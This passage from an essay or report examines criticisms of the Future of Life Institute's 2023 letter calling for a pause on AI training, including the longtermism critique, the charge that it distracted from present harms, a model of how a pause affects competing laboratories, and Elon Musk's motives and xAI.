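DAIR called FLI a "longtermist organization" and longtermism a "dangerous ideology". Longtermists hold that people in the far future matter as much as people alive today, and that there may be so many of them that protecting their chance to exist is among the most important things anyone can do. If a trillion people could still be born as long as humanity survives, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million would save a million lives on average. Critics object that such numbers make almost any present suffering look small.

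The critics had other reasons for suspicion. Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* reports the claim that longtermism has roots in the eugenics movement. It also quotes Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and historian of existential risk, who accused longtermists of creating the problem they now feared. Longtermists had promoted artificial general intelligence as humanity's saviour, Torres said, billionaires believed them, companies began to build it, and "suddenly they're freaking out". The DAIR statement points out that FLI had listed eugenics among technologies with "potentially catastrophic" effects, when its effects have been real since the nineteenth century. FLI's wording was clumsy, though it had named eugenics as something that society was right to stop.

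None of this shows that the letter's claims are false. If a beekeeper writes to the newspaper that a new pesticide is killing insects, he probably noticed because he keeps bees, but his hobby doesn't determine whether he is right. Longtermism may similarly explain why FLI wrote about losing control of civilisation rather than the wages of content moderators, and it is fair to criticise that choice. Torres may also be right about who encouraged the companies, but people who helped to create a danger can still describe it accurately.

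FLI's philosophy should make a reader more careful in one respect. A longtermist can think a one-in-ten-thousand risk worth raising the alarm over because so much is at stake, while most readers assume that anyone who raises an alarm thinks the danger fairly likely. FLI gave no probability for loss of control, so readers could not tell whether the letter was warning of a likely danger or a remote one, and they could reasonably have asked. But people can worry about propaganda, jobs or control over powerful machines without caring about the distant future, if the trouble might come within their own lifetime. DAIR's statement expressed no surprise at FLI, but dismay at how many computing professionals had signed, and most of those professionals were probably not longtermists.

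### The argument for distraction

The distraction charge can stand without any of these suspicions about FLI. It has three premises:

1. The public, the press and lawmakers have limited attention to give to AI.
2. FLI's letter used some of it on speculative risks, which left less for present harms.
3. Companies gain when people ignore the harms that their products already cause.
4. So the letter helped the companies.

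This is a claim about effects, like the charge of hype. Mitchell made a different claim when she told Reuters that the letter's priorities and narrative benefit "the supporters of FLI". She added that ignoring present harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have".

Kapoor and Narayanan made the most careful version of the charge of distraction. They agreed with FLI that misinformation, safety and the effect on work were three of the main risks of AI. But they argued in AI Snake Oil that, for each risk, FLI had chosen a speculative version over one that was already hurting people.

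| Subject | Speculative harm | Present harm |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | Propagandists flood the public with machine-made lies | People rely on a chatbot's mistakes |
| Work | AI makes all jobs obsolete | Companies use artists' work without payment and gain power over workers |
| Safety | Humanity loses control of AI | Attackers trick chatbots into leaking data or doing damage |

Kapoor and Narayanan gave examples of present harms. The technology site CNET had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial advice articles, and later found errors in 41. A Twitter thread about a dog saved by ChatGPT's correct diagnosis had gone viral, but they pointed out that nobody hears about the wrong diagnoses. Workers who filtered toxic material for ChatGPT had earned less than two dollars an hour. Users had already gotten nearly every chatbot on the market to reveal confidential details, and an assistant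 with access to someone's email would be a more serious target.

A pause in training would not have helped these people, because the models that harmed them would have stayed on sale. Kapoor and Narayanan suggested taxing AI companies to pay for the arts, and feared that a "feel-good" measure like a pause would draw attention away from difficult proposals like this one. This is a good objection to making a pause the main demand.

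The charge of distraction is less convincing as an objection to the whole letter. FLI asked about "propaganda and untruth" and about jobs before it asked about nonhuman minds. Its requests for liability and more accurate systems would also help people misled by chatbots. But FLI offered nothing comparable for the underpaid moderators or the artists, so the critics are most clearly right about the second pair in the table.

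The third pair overlaps more than it seems to. To stop an attacker from turning an assistant against its owner, engineers have to limit what the assistant can do when it follows the wrong instructions, and they need similar limits to guard against a system that acts against everybody's wishes. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that worries usually overlap in this way, and that one should generally assume that claims of distraction are false. That is too strong a starting assumption, because some remedies do compete. Cleaning bias and abuse out of training data, for example, might do little about loss of control.

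Experts on AI risk do not divide neatly into two camps either. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts chose, from 24 kinds of risk, the three that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power (23.5%), disinformation (22.1%), and dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality (21.6% each). Random choice would have given each risk 12.5%. The centralisation of power (a worry from the DAIR statement), disinformation (a worry FLI shared with its critics) and dangerous capabilities (a typical FLI worry) were therefore within two percentage points of each other.

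### Whether companies gain from it

The third premise is plausible up to a point. A company facing lawsuits from artists would rather see newspapers cover existential risk from AI than the lawsuits. But the same company may not want that coverage either, because frightened voters ask for regulation. Torben Swoboda, Risto Uuk and their colleagues make this point in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, where they call deliberately encouraging such fears a risky strategy for a company. Uuk works for FLI, so the paper is not an independent assessment of FLI's critics, but the argument is sound regardless of who makes it.

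Some executives have made the distraction charge themselves. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that current problems with AI deserved full attention and that he was sceptical of speculative, futuristic predictions. Aidan Gomez, whose company Cohere sells language models, criticised the focus on existential risk at the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Their objections would be odd if talk of catastrophe reliably protected companies from scrutiny. They may have been sincere, or may have thought that they could deal with rules about bias more cheaply than with rules about catastrophe.

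Companies that want no regulation could also benefit from the quarrel between FLI and DAIR. Both groups wanted audits or transparency, watermarks and legal responsibility for developers, but a lawmaker who hears them dismiss each other's concerns may conclude that the experts disagree about everything and that it is best to wait.

### Experiments on distraction

The second premise concerns people's thinking as well as newspaper coverage, and Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, have tested part of it. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in all: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, which keeps researchers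 from choosing a hypothesis after seeing the data.

Each experiment had four groups of participants. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate harms such as bias, a third read about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ between groups. Depending on the experiment, participants then judged whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be.

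The headlines about existential risk made people more worried about it. On a five-point scale, ratings of AI's capability to cause it rose by 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction charge were right about individuals, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. They rose by 0.18 in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the latter increase was not statistically significant after a correction for the large number of hypotheses. Whatever they had read, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

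One result in the second experiment did suggest distraction. People who had read about existential risk rated the *impact* of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After the correction, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. Hoes and Gilardi tested this again in the third experiment, which was larger and asked each participant to rate every outcome instead of one at random, and found no drop. The earlier result was most likely due to chance. Still, the title of their article is firmer than their statement that they found no "consistent evidence" of distraction. Hoes was also more careful in the University of Zurich's press release, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

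Hoes had no obvious wish to defend the people who warn of catastrophe, since she announced the result on social media with a reference to "sci-fi doom". But her participants did not have to choose between concerns. Someone can rate both bias and extinction at nine out of ten, but a reader with ten minutes for the news has to choose which to read about. The experiment also compared people who read about existential risk with people who read no headlines, whereas the critics feared that the letter would replace articles about present harms. And it measured opinions after five headlines, not after months of news coverage.

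### Lawmakers, journalists and funders

A survey of the public can't show how a legislature spends its time. Time that a committee spends on runaway AI can't be spent on the wages of content moderators, even if every member cares about both. Editors also have limited pages, and foundations have limited budgets. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, the Zurich result is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves these questions about institutions open. The review also mentions an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

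Existential risk did reach the people who set agendas. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public debates risk, notes that the subject had come up in the White House, in Downing Street and in the European Parliament before the British summit. Swoboda and his colleagues accept that the summit emphasised existential risk, but reply that international meetings naturally deal with global dangers, as climate summits discuss warming and not the loss of local habitats. That may excuse the choice of subject, but the summit's time still went to existential risk.

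Later government actions fit the distraction charge less well. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content, but vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. He worried that it would burden the state's AI companies, and argued that it overlooked dangers from smaller, specialised systems. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the House of Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

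These cases rule out the strongest version of the charge, in which talk of catastrophe pushes present harms off the agenda, but they can't rule out a weaker one. California's legislators spent time on a bill that never became law, and they might have used that time to protect artists. Nobody knows what they would have done without the debate that FLI helped to start, and the release of ChatGPT had made every kind of worry about AI more prominent at once.

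Campaigners who want the public to take AI seriously have since found a practical reason to talk about the present. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and communications groups, argue in a preprint that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public engagement, partly because people avoid thinking about their own deaths. They report that concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, warnings of extinction probably take little lasting attention away from present harms, because they don't hold people's attention for long.

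## The charge that signatories wanted time to catch up

In PC Gamer's *Tech luminaries including Musk and Wozniak beg AI pioneers to hit the brakes*, Jeremy Laird imagined a cynic saying that many of the signatories "could just want some time to catch up with the ...", but added that plenty more had nothing obvious to gain. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that some AI researchers were already questioning the motives behind the proposal on 29 March. The suspicion assumes that a pause would have helped companies trailing OpenAI, a claim that can be examined without knowing what the signatories were thinking.

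### What a pause does to the gap between companies

The letter asked laboratories to pause training only on systems "more powerful than GPT-4". The developer with the strongest system would have had to stop at once, while developers below that threshold could have kept training until they reached it. Competitors could therefore have caught up with the leader during the pause, but not overtaken it.

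In a hypothetical race between three AI companies, the leader has GPT-4 and is ready to train its successor. The near follower needs two months to match GPT-4, and the distant follower needs ten. All three improve at the same speed, so the gaps between them would stay the same without a pause.

Suppose all three obey a six-month pause. The distant follower never reaches the threshold, so it trains throughout and ends up four months behind instead of ten, a gain of six months. The near follower matches GPT-4 after two months and then has to stop too. It gains two months, and a longer pause would not increase that gain.

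The result is different if the leader had no larger system planned and was going to spend the six months improving GPT-4 anyway. The pause then does not slow it down, and the distant follower gets no closer than it would have otherwise. The near follower is worse off, because it has to wait at the threshold when it would have drawn level after two months and spent the next four pulling ahead.

Let *d* be the number of months a follower needs to match GPT-4, and *k* the number of months before the leader would have started a larger training run anyway. A six-month pause costs the leader max(6 − *k*, 0) months and the follower max(6 − *d*, 0) months. The follower's gain is the leader's loss minus its own:

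| | Leader ready to train now (*k* = 0) | Leader ready in four months (*k* = 4) | Leader ready in six months or later (*k* ≥ 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant follower (*d* = 10) | gains 6 months | gains 2 months | no change |
| Near follower (*d* = 2) | gains 2 months | loses 2 months | loses 4 months |

These figures assume that every company complies. If the leader trains in secret, the followers gain nothing. If the leader stops and the near follower ignores the threshold, the near follower gains all six months and finishes four months ahead of the leader. Benjamin Kuipers, a signatory whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed, thought a pause was unlikely, partly because the companies did not trust each other to keep to one.

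The figures also assume that a company makes no progress on its next system while its training is paused. But the letter left companies free to buy chips, collect data and do research. If half the work on a new model is like this, six months without training delays the leader by only three months. A follower waiting at the threshold can do the same work, so the distant follower's gain falls from six months to three and the near follower's from two to one.

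The leader might also make up time afterwards by using the chips it bought during the pause for a bigger training run than it could have started before. If it recovers four of its six lost months this way, the distant follower keeps a gain of only two. A longer pause would increase the follower's gain. FLI asked for *at least* six months, and if the pause had lasted a year, the distant follower could have gained all ten.

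The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023) states that six months was "not long enough" for other countries to catch up. In the example, six months is long enough for the near follower to catch up. It is too short for the distant follower, but even that follower would benefit from a smaller gap, so the FAQ's answer doesn't refute the charge.

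Andrew Ng wrote in a tweet, which Kahn quotes, that a government pause would be "anti-competitive". This seems to conflict with the charge that a pause would help competitors catch up. Ng did not explain the word in the tweet, but the right-hand column of the table shows one way he could have been right. A pause that does not harm the leader still stops its closest rivals from overtaking it.

### Whether OpenAI had anything to pause

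The charge depends heavily on what OpenAI was planning in March 2023. FLI seems to have thought that OpenAI was already training GPT-5. A draft of the letter, quoted in Wired's *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT*, asked for a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4 "(including the currently-being-trained GPT-5)". That night Wired added a note that the draft had contained an error, along with a comment from OpenAI spokeswoman Hannah Wong that the company was not training GPT-5.

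SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says startup currently not training GPT-5 AI model* (2023) reports that Altman said the same at an MIT event on 13 April: "We are not and won't for some time." He pointed out that OpenAI had waited six months between training GPT-4 and releasing it. He also complained that FLI had ignored the safety issues raised by other things OpenAI was doing "on top of GPT-4". The company had just announced plugins, which let the model take actions on a user's behalf. Five days later, Meyer (2023) quoted him in Fortune as saying that the era of "these giant models" was ending and that OpenAI would make them better in other ways.

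If Altman was telling the truth, and "some time" meant at least six months, a six-month pause would not have stalled OpenAI. The letter allowed work on existing systems, so the company could have kept adding plugins to GPT-4. The pause would not have helped any competitor catch up, and a company just behind OpenAI would have lost its chance to overtake it.

Altman's statement may not be fully reliable, because he was answering people who accused his company of racing and had an interest in denying it. "GPT-5" is also a product name, whereas the letter covered any system more powerful than GPT-4, whatever OpenAI called it. A pause would also have kept the company from changing its plans if a rival drew close. OpenAI did not launch GPT-5 until August 2025 (Fortune, 2025), which is consistent with Altman's statement but doesn't establish when training began.

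His statement matters much less for the signatories' motives, which depended on what they believed at the time. Anyone who signed a draft with the mistaken wording had read that OpenAI was already training GPT-5, and could have signed hoping to stop it. FLI's mistake therefore leaves the charge a little stronger as a claim about motives than as a claim about effects.

Observers thought the letter was aimed at OpenAI. The Decoder's *Musk, Wozniak, Bengio* detected an undertone directed at OpenAI and Microsoft. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *If AI scaling is to be shut down, let it be for a coherent reason*, also presumed OpenAI was the main target. Aaronson, who was spending the year there working on the theory of AI safety, wrote that many people inside the company had discussed slowing down or even argued forcefully for it. These people had no reason to want OpenAI's competitors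 to catch up.

### Signatories with a business in AI

FLI said in its FAQs that over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors had signed. The number of executives is weak evidence for the charge, because FLI did not say how many of their companies had anything to do with AI.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s PDF of 5 May is more useful because it gives the affiliations of about 110 prominent signatories. By then, FLI had said the names at the top of its list were genuine. Most of the 110 are academics. Roughly a dozen ran or worked for companies that develop AI, including Elon Musk, whose AI company needs to be discussed separately.

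Of the other signatories, Emad Mostaque, then chief executive of Stability AI, fits the charge best. His company, known for the image generator Stable Diffusion, was competing for attention and investment in a market that OpenAI dominated. He told Wired that it was time to "put commercial priorities to the side" and pause for everyone's sake. But the pause would not have required Stability AI to put anything aside unless it was about to train a system more powerful than GPT-4. In May, Fortune (2023) reported that he was worried about AI agents that people could not control, and also that his company was "racing ahead" with new products. He wasn't breaking the letter's terms, but he could expect some suspicion for asking competitors to make a sacrifice that he didn't have to make himself.

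An interviewer could have tested Mostaque's sincerity by asking whether he would also have signed a letter that set the threshold at his own company's best model. That pause would have stopped everybody where they stood, so nobody could have caught up. A signatory who cared only about safety might still have preferred the original threshold, on the grounds that weaker systems are less dangerous, but Mostaque's answer would have been better evidence of his motives than his signature is.

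Mostaque resigned in March 2024 after quarrels with investors and the departure of many senior staff, according to Fortune (2024). He said he would work on the concentration of power in AI. Six months without a new model from OpenAI would probably not have solved his company's problems.

Connor Leahy ran Conjecture, which Kahn describes as another AI lab. Kahn lists him among the signatories but quotes no explanation from him. Leahy's job shows that he might have gained from a pause, but it does not show whether he wanted one for that reason. The same is true of Andrew Critch and Nick Hay, the chief executive and a co-founder of the start-up Encultured AI. Jaan Tallinn, the FLI co-founder, had a financial interest as an investor. He had led the first large funding round of Anthropic, which competed more closely with OpenAI than any of these start-ups did.

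Some signatories had competing commercial interests. Craig Peters, the chief executive of Getty Images, also signed. Getty sells licences for photographs, so it competes with image generators like Mostaque's, and a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4 would not have given either man an advantage over the other.

Simeon Campos, who ran a start-up called SaferAI, came closer to asking for time to catch up, and he did so openly. He told Time that society should slow down the largest systems and "accelerate alternative AGI architectures that are safe and formally verifiable by design", as Perrigo reported in *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes* (2023). Campos wanted a different kind of AI to overtake the kind OpenAI was building because, he said, even the inventors of current systems do not know how they work or how to limit what they do. If he was right, giving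 the alternatives more time was a safety measure, even if some people might also have made money from it.

### Google, DeepMind and the laboratories that did not sign

Google is a better test of the charge than any start-up, because it was behind OpenAI and had far more money at stake than Stability AI or Conjecture. It had declared a "Code Red" and rushed out Bard in response to ChatGPT. If a pause helped companies that were behind, Google's executives should have welcomed the letter, but none of them signed it. The heads of DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign either, and Altman's apparent signature was fake.

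These companies were the best placed to profit from a pause, but they did not ask for one. One possible reason is that a near follower gains little from a pause and may lose by it, as the example shows. Another is that the executives wanted to keep building and thought any advantage over OpenAI too small to justify stopping.

Perrigo counted at least four Google employees among the first signatories, three of them at DeepMind, though he could not confirm that every signature was genuine. The Future of Life Institute's later list includes three DeepMind researchers, Victoria Krakovna, Zachary Kenton and Ramana Kumar. They were asking for a limit on what DeepMind itself could train, at a time when it was one of the few laboratories that might have gone beyond GPT-4. This weakens the argument that they wanted their employer to catch up with OpenAI. Krakovna had also co-founded the institute,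 which explains her signature much better than Google's market position does.

### Signatories without a product

Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, whom FLI consulted about the text, were professors with no frontier model to sell. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter pleading for safer AI systems* describes a press conference with FLI at which Bengio said that powerful tools could have harmful uses and that "society is not ready to deal with that". He wanted better ways to audit large systems, and international talks like those on nuclear weapons. He said "we have to start somewhere", though he did not think six months would be enough to find all the solutions.

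Other academics gave similar reasons. Padhraic Smyth, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, told Shani Murray that researchers lacked the tools to work out what a trained model could do. He thought it was time to "put the common good ahead of commercial interests". Marc Rotenberg, who directed the Center for AI and Digital Policy, was more hostile to OpenAI, though he had no chatbot of his own to promote. Wired reported that his group planned to ask the US Federal Trade Commission to investigate the company and ban upgrades to ChatGPT until it had proper safeguards.

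Academics also had an interest in a pause, as Aaronson describes. An academic friend who had long been sceptical about AI catastrophe said that he and his colleagues had started writing papers on the safety of ChatGPT, but GPT-4 made their work obsolete a few months later, and he wondered whether GPT-5 would do the same to their papers on GPT-4. Aaronson joked that six months might not be enough to save civilisation but was just enough to get papers into AI conferences.

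This friend did want time to catch up with the subject of his research, but his complaint is also a good argument for a pause. If outsiders need six months to find the faults in a model and companies replace it after four, customers will always be using a model that nobody outside has properly examined. Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin, who also signed, made the argument without mentioning papers. He told Wired that he was not personally concerned about existential dangers, but that people should get some experience of how a model can be "used and misused" before companies race to build the next one. A self-interested reason can still be sound, so one has to judge the argument for outside testing on its merits.

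### What early signatories said when asked

Struckman and Kupiec provide the most systematic evidence about why people signed. They emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public, plus nearly every early signatory connected with their university, MIT. They offered each person a half-hour interview or, for those with less time, one of two questionnaires. The 37 participants lived on five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives.

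All of them thought companies were developing AI too fast, and none trusted the free market alone with it. A large majority did not expect the apocalypse described in parts of the letter. They talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and the concentration of power in a few companies. The roboticist Alan Winfield objected to companies making vast sums from publicly funded science. His complaint was against the leading companies, but it would remain if a competitor overtook OpenAI.

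The most relevant signatory to this charge is Alessandro Perilli, who ran a research and development firm. He said he did not "want OpenAI (or any other company) to stop doing what it's doing". He wanted regulators to be able to inspect training data and methods, without making AI so troublesome to sell that companies gave up. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a research director at Northeastern University, thought the letter asked for the wrong thing for the wrong reasons, but signed because its main signatories were likely to attract attention. If both were being honest, they signed despite the letter's call for a pause.

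People do not report their own motives reliably, however, and this study gave them several opportunities to look good. Struckman and Kupiec let every interviewee read and approve how they were portrayed, so anyone who had revealed a selfish reason could have asked for changes. About three-quarters of the people they emailed did not reply, for unknown reasons, and those with selfish motives could have been among them. Most of the conversations took place in late April and early May, when everybody knew that no laboratory had stopped, so it was easy for signatories to say they had never expected a pause. Fortune (2023) reported that Musk said the same at a conference in June.

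The study also provides the least evidence about the people whom the charge fits best. Neither Mostaque nor Leahy is among the participants whom Struckman and Kupiec thank by name, though some participants stayed anonymous. Most of those named are academics, who had little to gain from a pause. The participants' answers show that the charge is wrong about the typical early signatory, but they aren't evidence about the motives of an executive who did not take part.

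### How much a benefit to a few can explain

More than 30,000 people signed the letter, and very few of them owned or ran a company that would have gained on OpenAI during a pause. If FLI's staff wrote the text, as FLI says, Mostaque's business interests could explain why he signed it, but not why FLI wrote it or chose GPT-4 as the threshold.

A cynic can fairly reply that the number of signatures proves little, because the famous names brought nearly all the publicity. But the letter would have lost little without most of the signatories who had a stake in a company trying to catch up. Without Mostaque, Leahy, Tallinn and the founders of Encultured AI, the text would have been the same, and Bengio, Russell and nearly all the other academics who gave the letter its scientific authority would still have been on the list. Only Musk would have been a serious loss, since newspapers put his name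 in their headlines, and his interests cannot be judged from anyone else's reasons for signing.

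## Elon Musk, xAI and what the record shows

Musk was founding a competitor to OpenAI when he signed the letter, so he had more to gain from a pause than any other prominent signatory. He had also warned about AI for most of a decade and had helped found OpenAI partly because of those worries.

### From OpenAI to xAI

In December 2015 Musk, Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever launched OpenAI as a non-profit laboratory. Musk later testified that he had wanted a "counterpoint" to Google, which then had "all the money, all the computers and all the talent", according to AP's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026).

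Musk resigned from OpenAI's board in February 2018. In counterclaims filed in April 2025, after Musk had sued the company, OpenAI (2025) said that in 2017 he had demanded to be chief executive of a planned for-profit company, own most of its shares and control most of its board. When the other founders refused, he proposed merging the laboratory into his car company, Tesla, and they refused that too. OpenAI was Musk's competitor as well as his opponent in court when it wrote this. But the filing quotes several of his emails, and at the trial in 2026 he did not deny that he had wanted control at first. He called this "standard practice" and said he would have had to give up control as more investors joined, according to The Verge's live coverage (Lopatto and Robertson, 2026).

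The two sides were quarrelling again by late 2022. Musk asked Altman about a $10 billion Microsoft investment and, in a text message, called it a "bait and switch." Altman answered, "I agree this feels bad." Jurors saw the message, according to The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission*. Musk therefore had a grievance against OpenAI before it released GPT-4, whatever he thought about safety.

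The events of 2023 followed quickly:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February | Reporters learn that Musk is approaching researchers about a new laboratory to rival OpenAI |
| 9 March | Musk incorporates X.AI Corp. in Nevada |
| 14 March | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 22 March | Date on the letter |
| 29 March | Newspapers report the letter, many with Musk's name in the headline |
| April | Reporters learn that Musk has bought about 10,000 GPUs, the chips on which companies train AI models, and find the Nevada filing |
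| 12 July | Musk publicly launches xAI |
| 22 September | Six months after the date on the letter |
| November | xAI releases its chatbot, Grok, to a limited group of users |

Musk therefore incorporated xAI on 9 March, thirteen days before the date on the letter. Some coverage of the 2026 trial reverses the order. Lopatto and Robertson wrote that he signed "shortly before he incorporated his own xAI", and the same wording appears in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle over OpenAI*. Musk can't have signed the finished letter before 9 March, because FLI set the threshold at GPT-4 and cited OpenAI's report on that model, which came out on 14 March. OpenAI has the order right in its counterclaims, although it gives only the month of the incorporation and puts Musk's support for the pause "days after" it.

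Musk filed the papers for xAI five days before GPT-4 came out, and before the letter was published. This order rules out the most flattering version of events, in which he asked the laboratories to stop, saw that they would not, and only then decided to build an AI system himself. It also rules out a story that OpenAI comes close to telling in its opening pages, in which the success of GPT-4 provoked him into founding a competitor.

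Registering a company takes little effort, so an incorporation alone would be weak evidence of serious plans. Musk's wealth manager, Jared Birchall, had registered a company called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies in September 2017, during the argument over control, and the other founders then refused to go along with the plan. In 2023, however, Musk was also recruiting researchers and buying thousands of chips, reportedly for a project at Twitter, which he had bought in October 2022. The letter's terms did not prohibit the incorporation, the recruiting or the chip purchases.

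### What OpenAI alleged about the pause

In paragraphs 59 to 63 of its counterclaims, OpenAI alleges that Musk "quietly" created xAI in March 2023 and "noisily supported" the pause soon afterwards. It says his lawyer demanded confidential documents from OpenAI a few weeks later without mentioning the new company. OpenAI also alleges that Musk spent the months before xAI's July launch recruiting researchers with the promise of a rival laboratory.

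In paragraph 60, OpenAI alleges that the effect of the pause "would have been to stall OpenAI" while all others, "most notably Musk, caught up". Some news reports turned this claim about the pause's effect into an allegation that Musk had backed it in order to stall OpenAI, which is not in that paragraph.

The reporters had some excuse, because two paragraphs earlier OpenAI accuses Musk of a campaign "designed to take down OpenAI and clear the field for himself", and it includes his support for the pause in its account of that campaign. But it quotes no message and names no witness to show why he signed. OpenAI also states at the start of the counterclaims that it makes its allegations about other people's acts "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for what a party believes but does not know first-hand.

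Even as a claim about effects, paragraph 60 is hard to reconcile with Altman's statement in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5. OpenAI may have meant another system more powerful than GPT-4, but it doesn't mention one in the paragraph.

The phrase "caught up" is also too strong for xAI. A pause starting on the letter's date would have ended on 22 September, ten weeks after xAI's launch and about six weeks before the company had a public model. By xAI's own account, the first version of Grok scored below GPT-4 on standard tests. The pause would therefore barely have constrained xAI, which would have stayed under the capability threshold for all six months without changing its plans.

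Musk could still have gained something. Like the distant follower in the earlier example, xAI could have narrowed the gap by up to six months if OpenAI had been about to train a larger system. That would have helped a new company, but not enough for it to catch up. A company that needed eighteen months to match GPT-4 in March would still have needed twelve in September. Musk was also hiring, and researchers whose laboratory could not train its next model might have been easier to recruit.

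Musk asked OpenAI to accept a limit that would have had almost no effect on his own company. That is a fair reason not to treat his signature as a sacrifice. It is weaker evidence that he signed to gain an advantage, because he did not choose the limit, and it would have affected his company just as little if he had cared only about safety.

### How long Musk kept the company quiet

FLI listed Musk among the signatories as chief executive of SpaceX, Tesla and Twitter. His entry did not include the AI company he had just founded, which he could have disclosed in a sentence. This omission is the most damaging fact about his signature, because people weighing an appeal for restraint want to know whether the person making it competes with those who would have to stop.

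However, OpenAI makes the secrecy sound longer than it was. It writes that Musk did not publicly announce the formation of xAI until 12 July, which is true of the official launch. But the press had written about his recruiting in February. Newspapers found the Nevada filing in mid-April, and on 17 April Musk told Fox News that he would build an alternative to ChatGPT, which he called TruthGPT. The public therefore learned of the company about five weeks after he founded it, and a little over two weeks after the letter became news.

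The same dates weaken OpenAI's complaint about the documents. OpenAI alleges that Musk asked for them "without ever disclosing he was building a competitor in secret", and that he criticised it on television two weeks after getting access. That CNBC interview was in mid-May, so he must have gained access around the start of May. By then anyone at OpenAI who read the business news knew about his company. He may still have misled OpenAI about why he wanted the documents, but he could hardly have hidden that he was a competitor.

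Those two weeks still mattered, because most people who formed an opinion of the letter did so in the days after 29 March, when headlines mentioned Musk but not his company.

### Musk's gifts to FLI

Musk's donations to FLI gave critics another reason to connect him with the letter. He donated $10 million in January 2015 for research on keeping AI beneficial. In 2021 the Musk Foundation gave about €3.5 million ($4 million), according to the EU's lobbying register. Musk was also one of FLI's outside advisers.

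Tegmark told Reuters that he found it "quite hilarious" when people said Musk was trying to slow down the competition. He said that Musk had played no part in drafting the letter and that it was not about one company. The dates of Musk's donations support Tegmark as far as FLI is concerned. Musk made the first donation eleven months before OpenAI existed and the second more than a year before ChatGPT came out, so he can't have been paying for a letter against GPT-4's successors. FLI also did not depend on him by 2023. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, had given it cryptocurrency with a nominal value of more than $600 million.

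An organisation can still want to please a past donor without any instructions from him, and FLI would have been wise to mention the donations next to Musk's name. But Tegmark's answer does not help Musk much, because Musk could have had his own reasons for wanting the letter to succeed even if he neither wrote nor paid for it.

### What Musk said about signing

At a conference in June 2023, Musk said he "didn't think anyone would actually agree" to a pause. In November he said he had known that signing the letter was "futile" and had wanted to be on record as recommending a pause.

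If Musk expected no pause, he probably did not count on one to help xAI. That expectation would not have been unusual, since many other early signatories told Struckman and Kupiec that they had little hope of a pause. But he gave both explanations after the letter had failed and newspapers had written about his company. They were also the easiest explanations to give, because if he had said he badly wanted everyone to stop, people would have asked why he was buying chips.

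Low expectations for the letter are also weaker evidence against a cynical motive in Musk's case than in a professor's. Musk gave up nothing by signing, and a pause might have given xAI several months to catch up, so even a slim chance of one could have been worth having. The computer scientists who expected little from the letter had nothing comparable to gain.

Musk's recollections are also not always reliable. In a 2023 post he wrote that he had donated about $100 million to OpenAI. Lopatto and Robertson reported that on the witness stand he gave the figure as $38 million "in monetary terms" and added that he had also contributed his reputation. The discrepancy does not prove that he misremembered or misrepresented his reasons for signing the letter, but it is a reason not to rely on his account alone.

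Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, dismissed the letter as virtue signalling that would have no real effect. Musk came close to conceding this in November when he explained that he had signed a letter he thought futile in order to be on record, which means he signed for what his signature would show about him. Hoffman had interests of his own. He was an early backer of OpenAI and sat on its board until March 2023, and he was also a director of Microsoft and a co-founder of another AI company, Inflection. But his criticism doesn't depend on trusting him, because anyone could see that the laboratories were carrying on with their work.

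A futile warning can also have a better purpose. An engineer who expects her managers to ignore a safety memo may write it anyway, so that nobody can later claim the danger was unknown. But people would think less of her if they learned she was running a competing project with the same fault.

### The trial of 2026

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in February 2024 in a California court, withdrew the case that June and filed a new one in federal court two months later. He accused them of breaking a promise to keep OpenAI a non-profit. The trial opened in Oakland in late April 2026, and Musk testified for more than seven hours over three days, The Indian Express reported.

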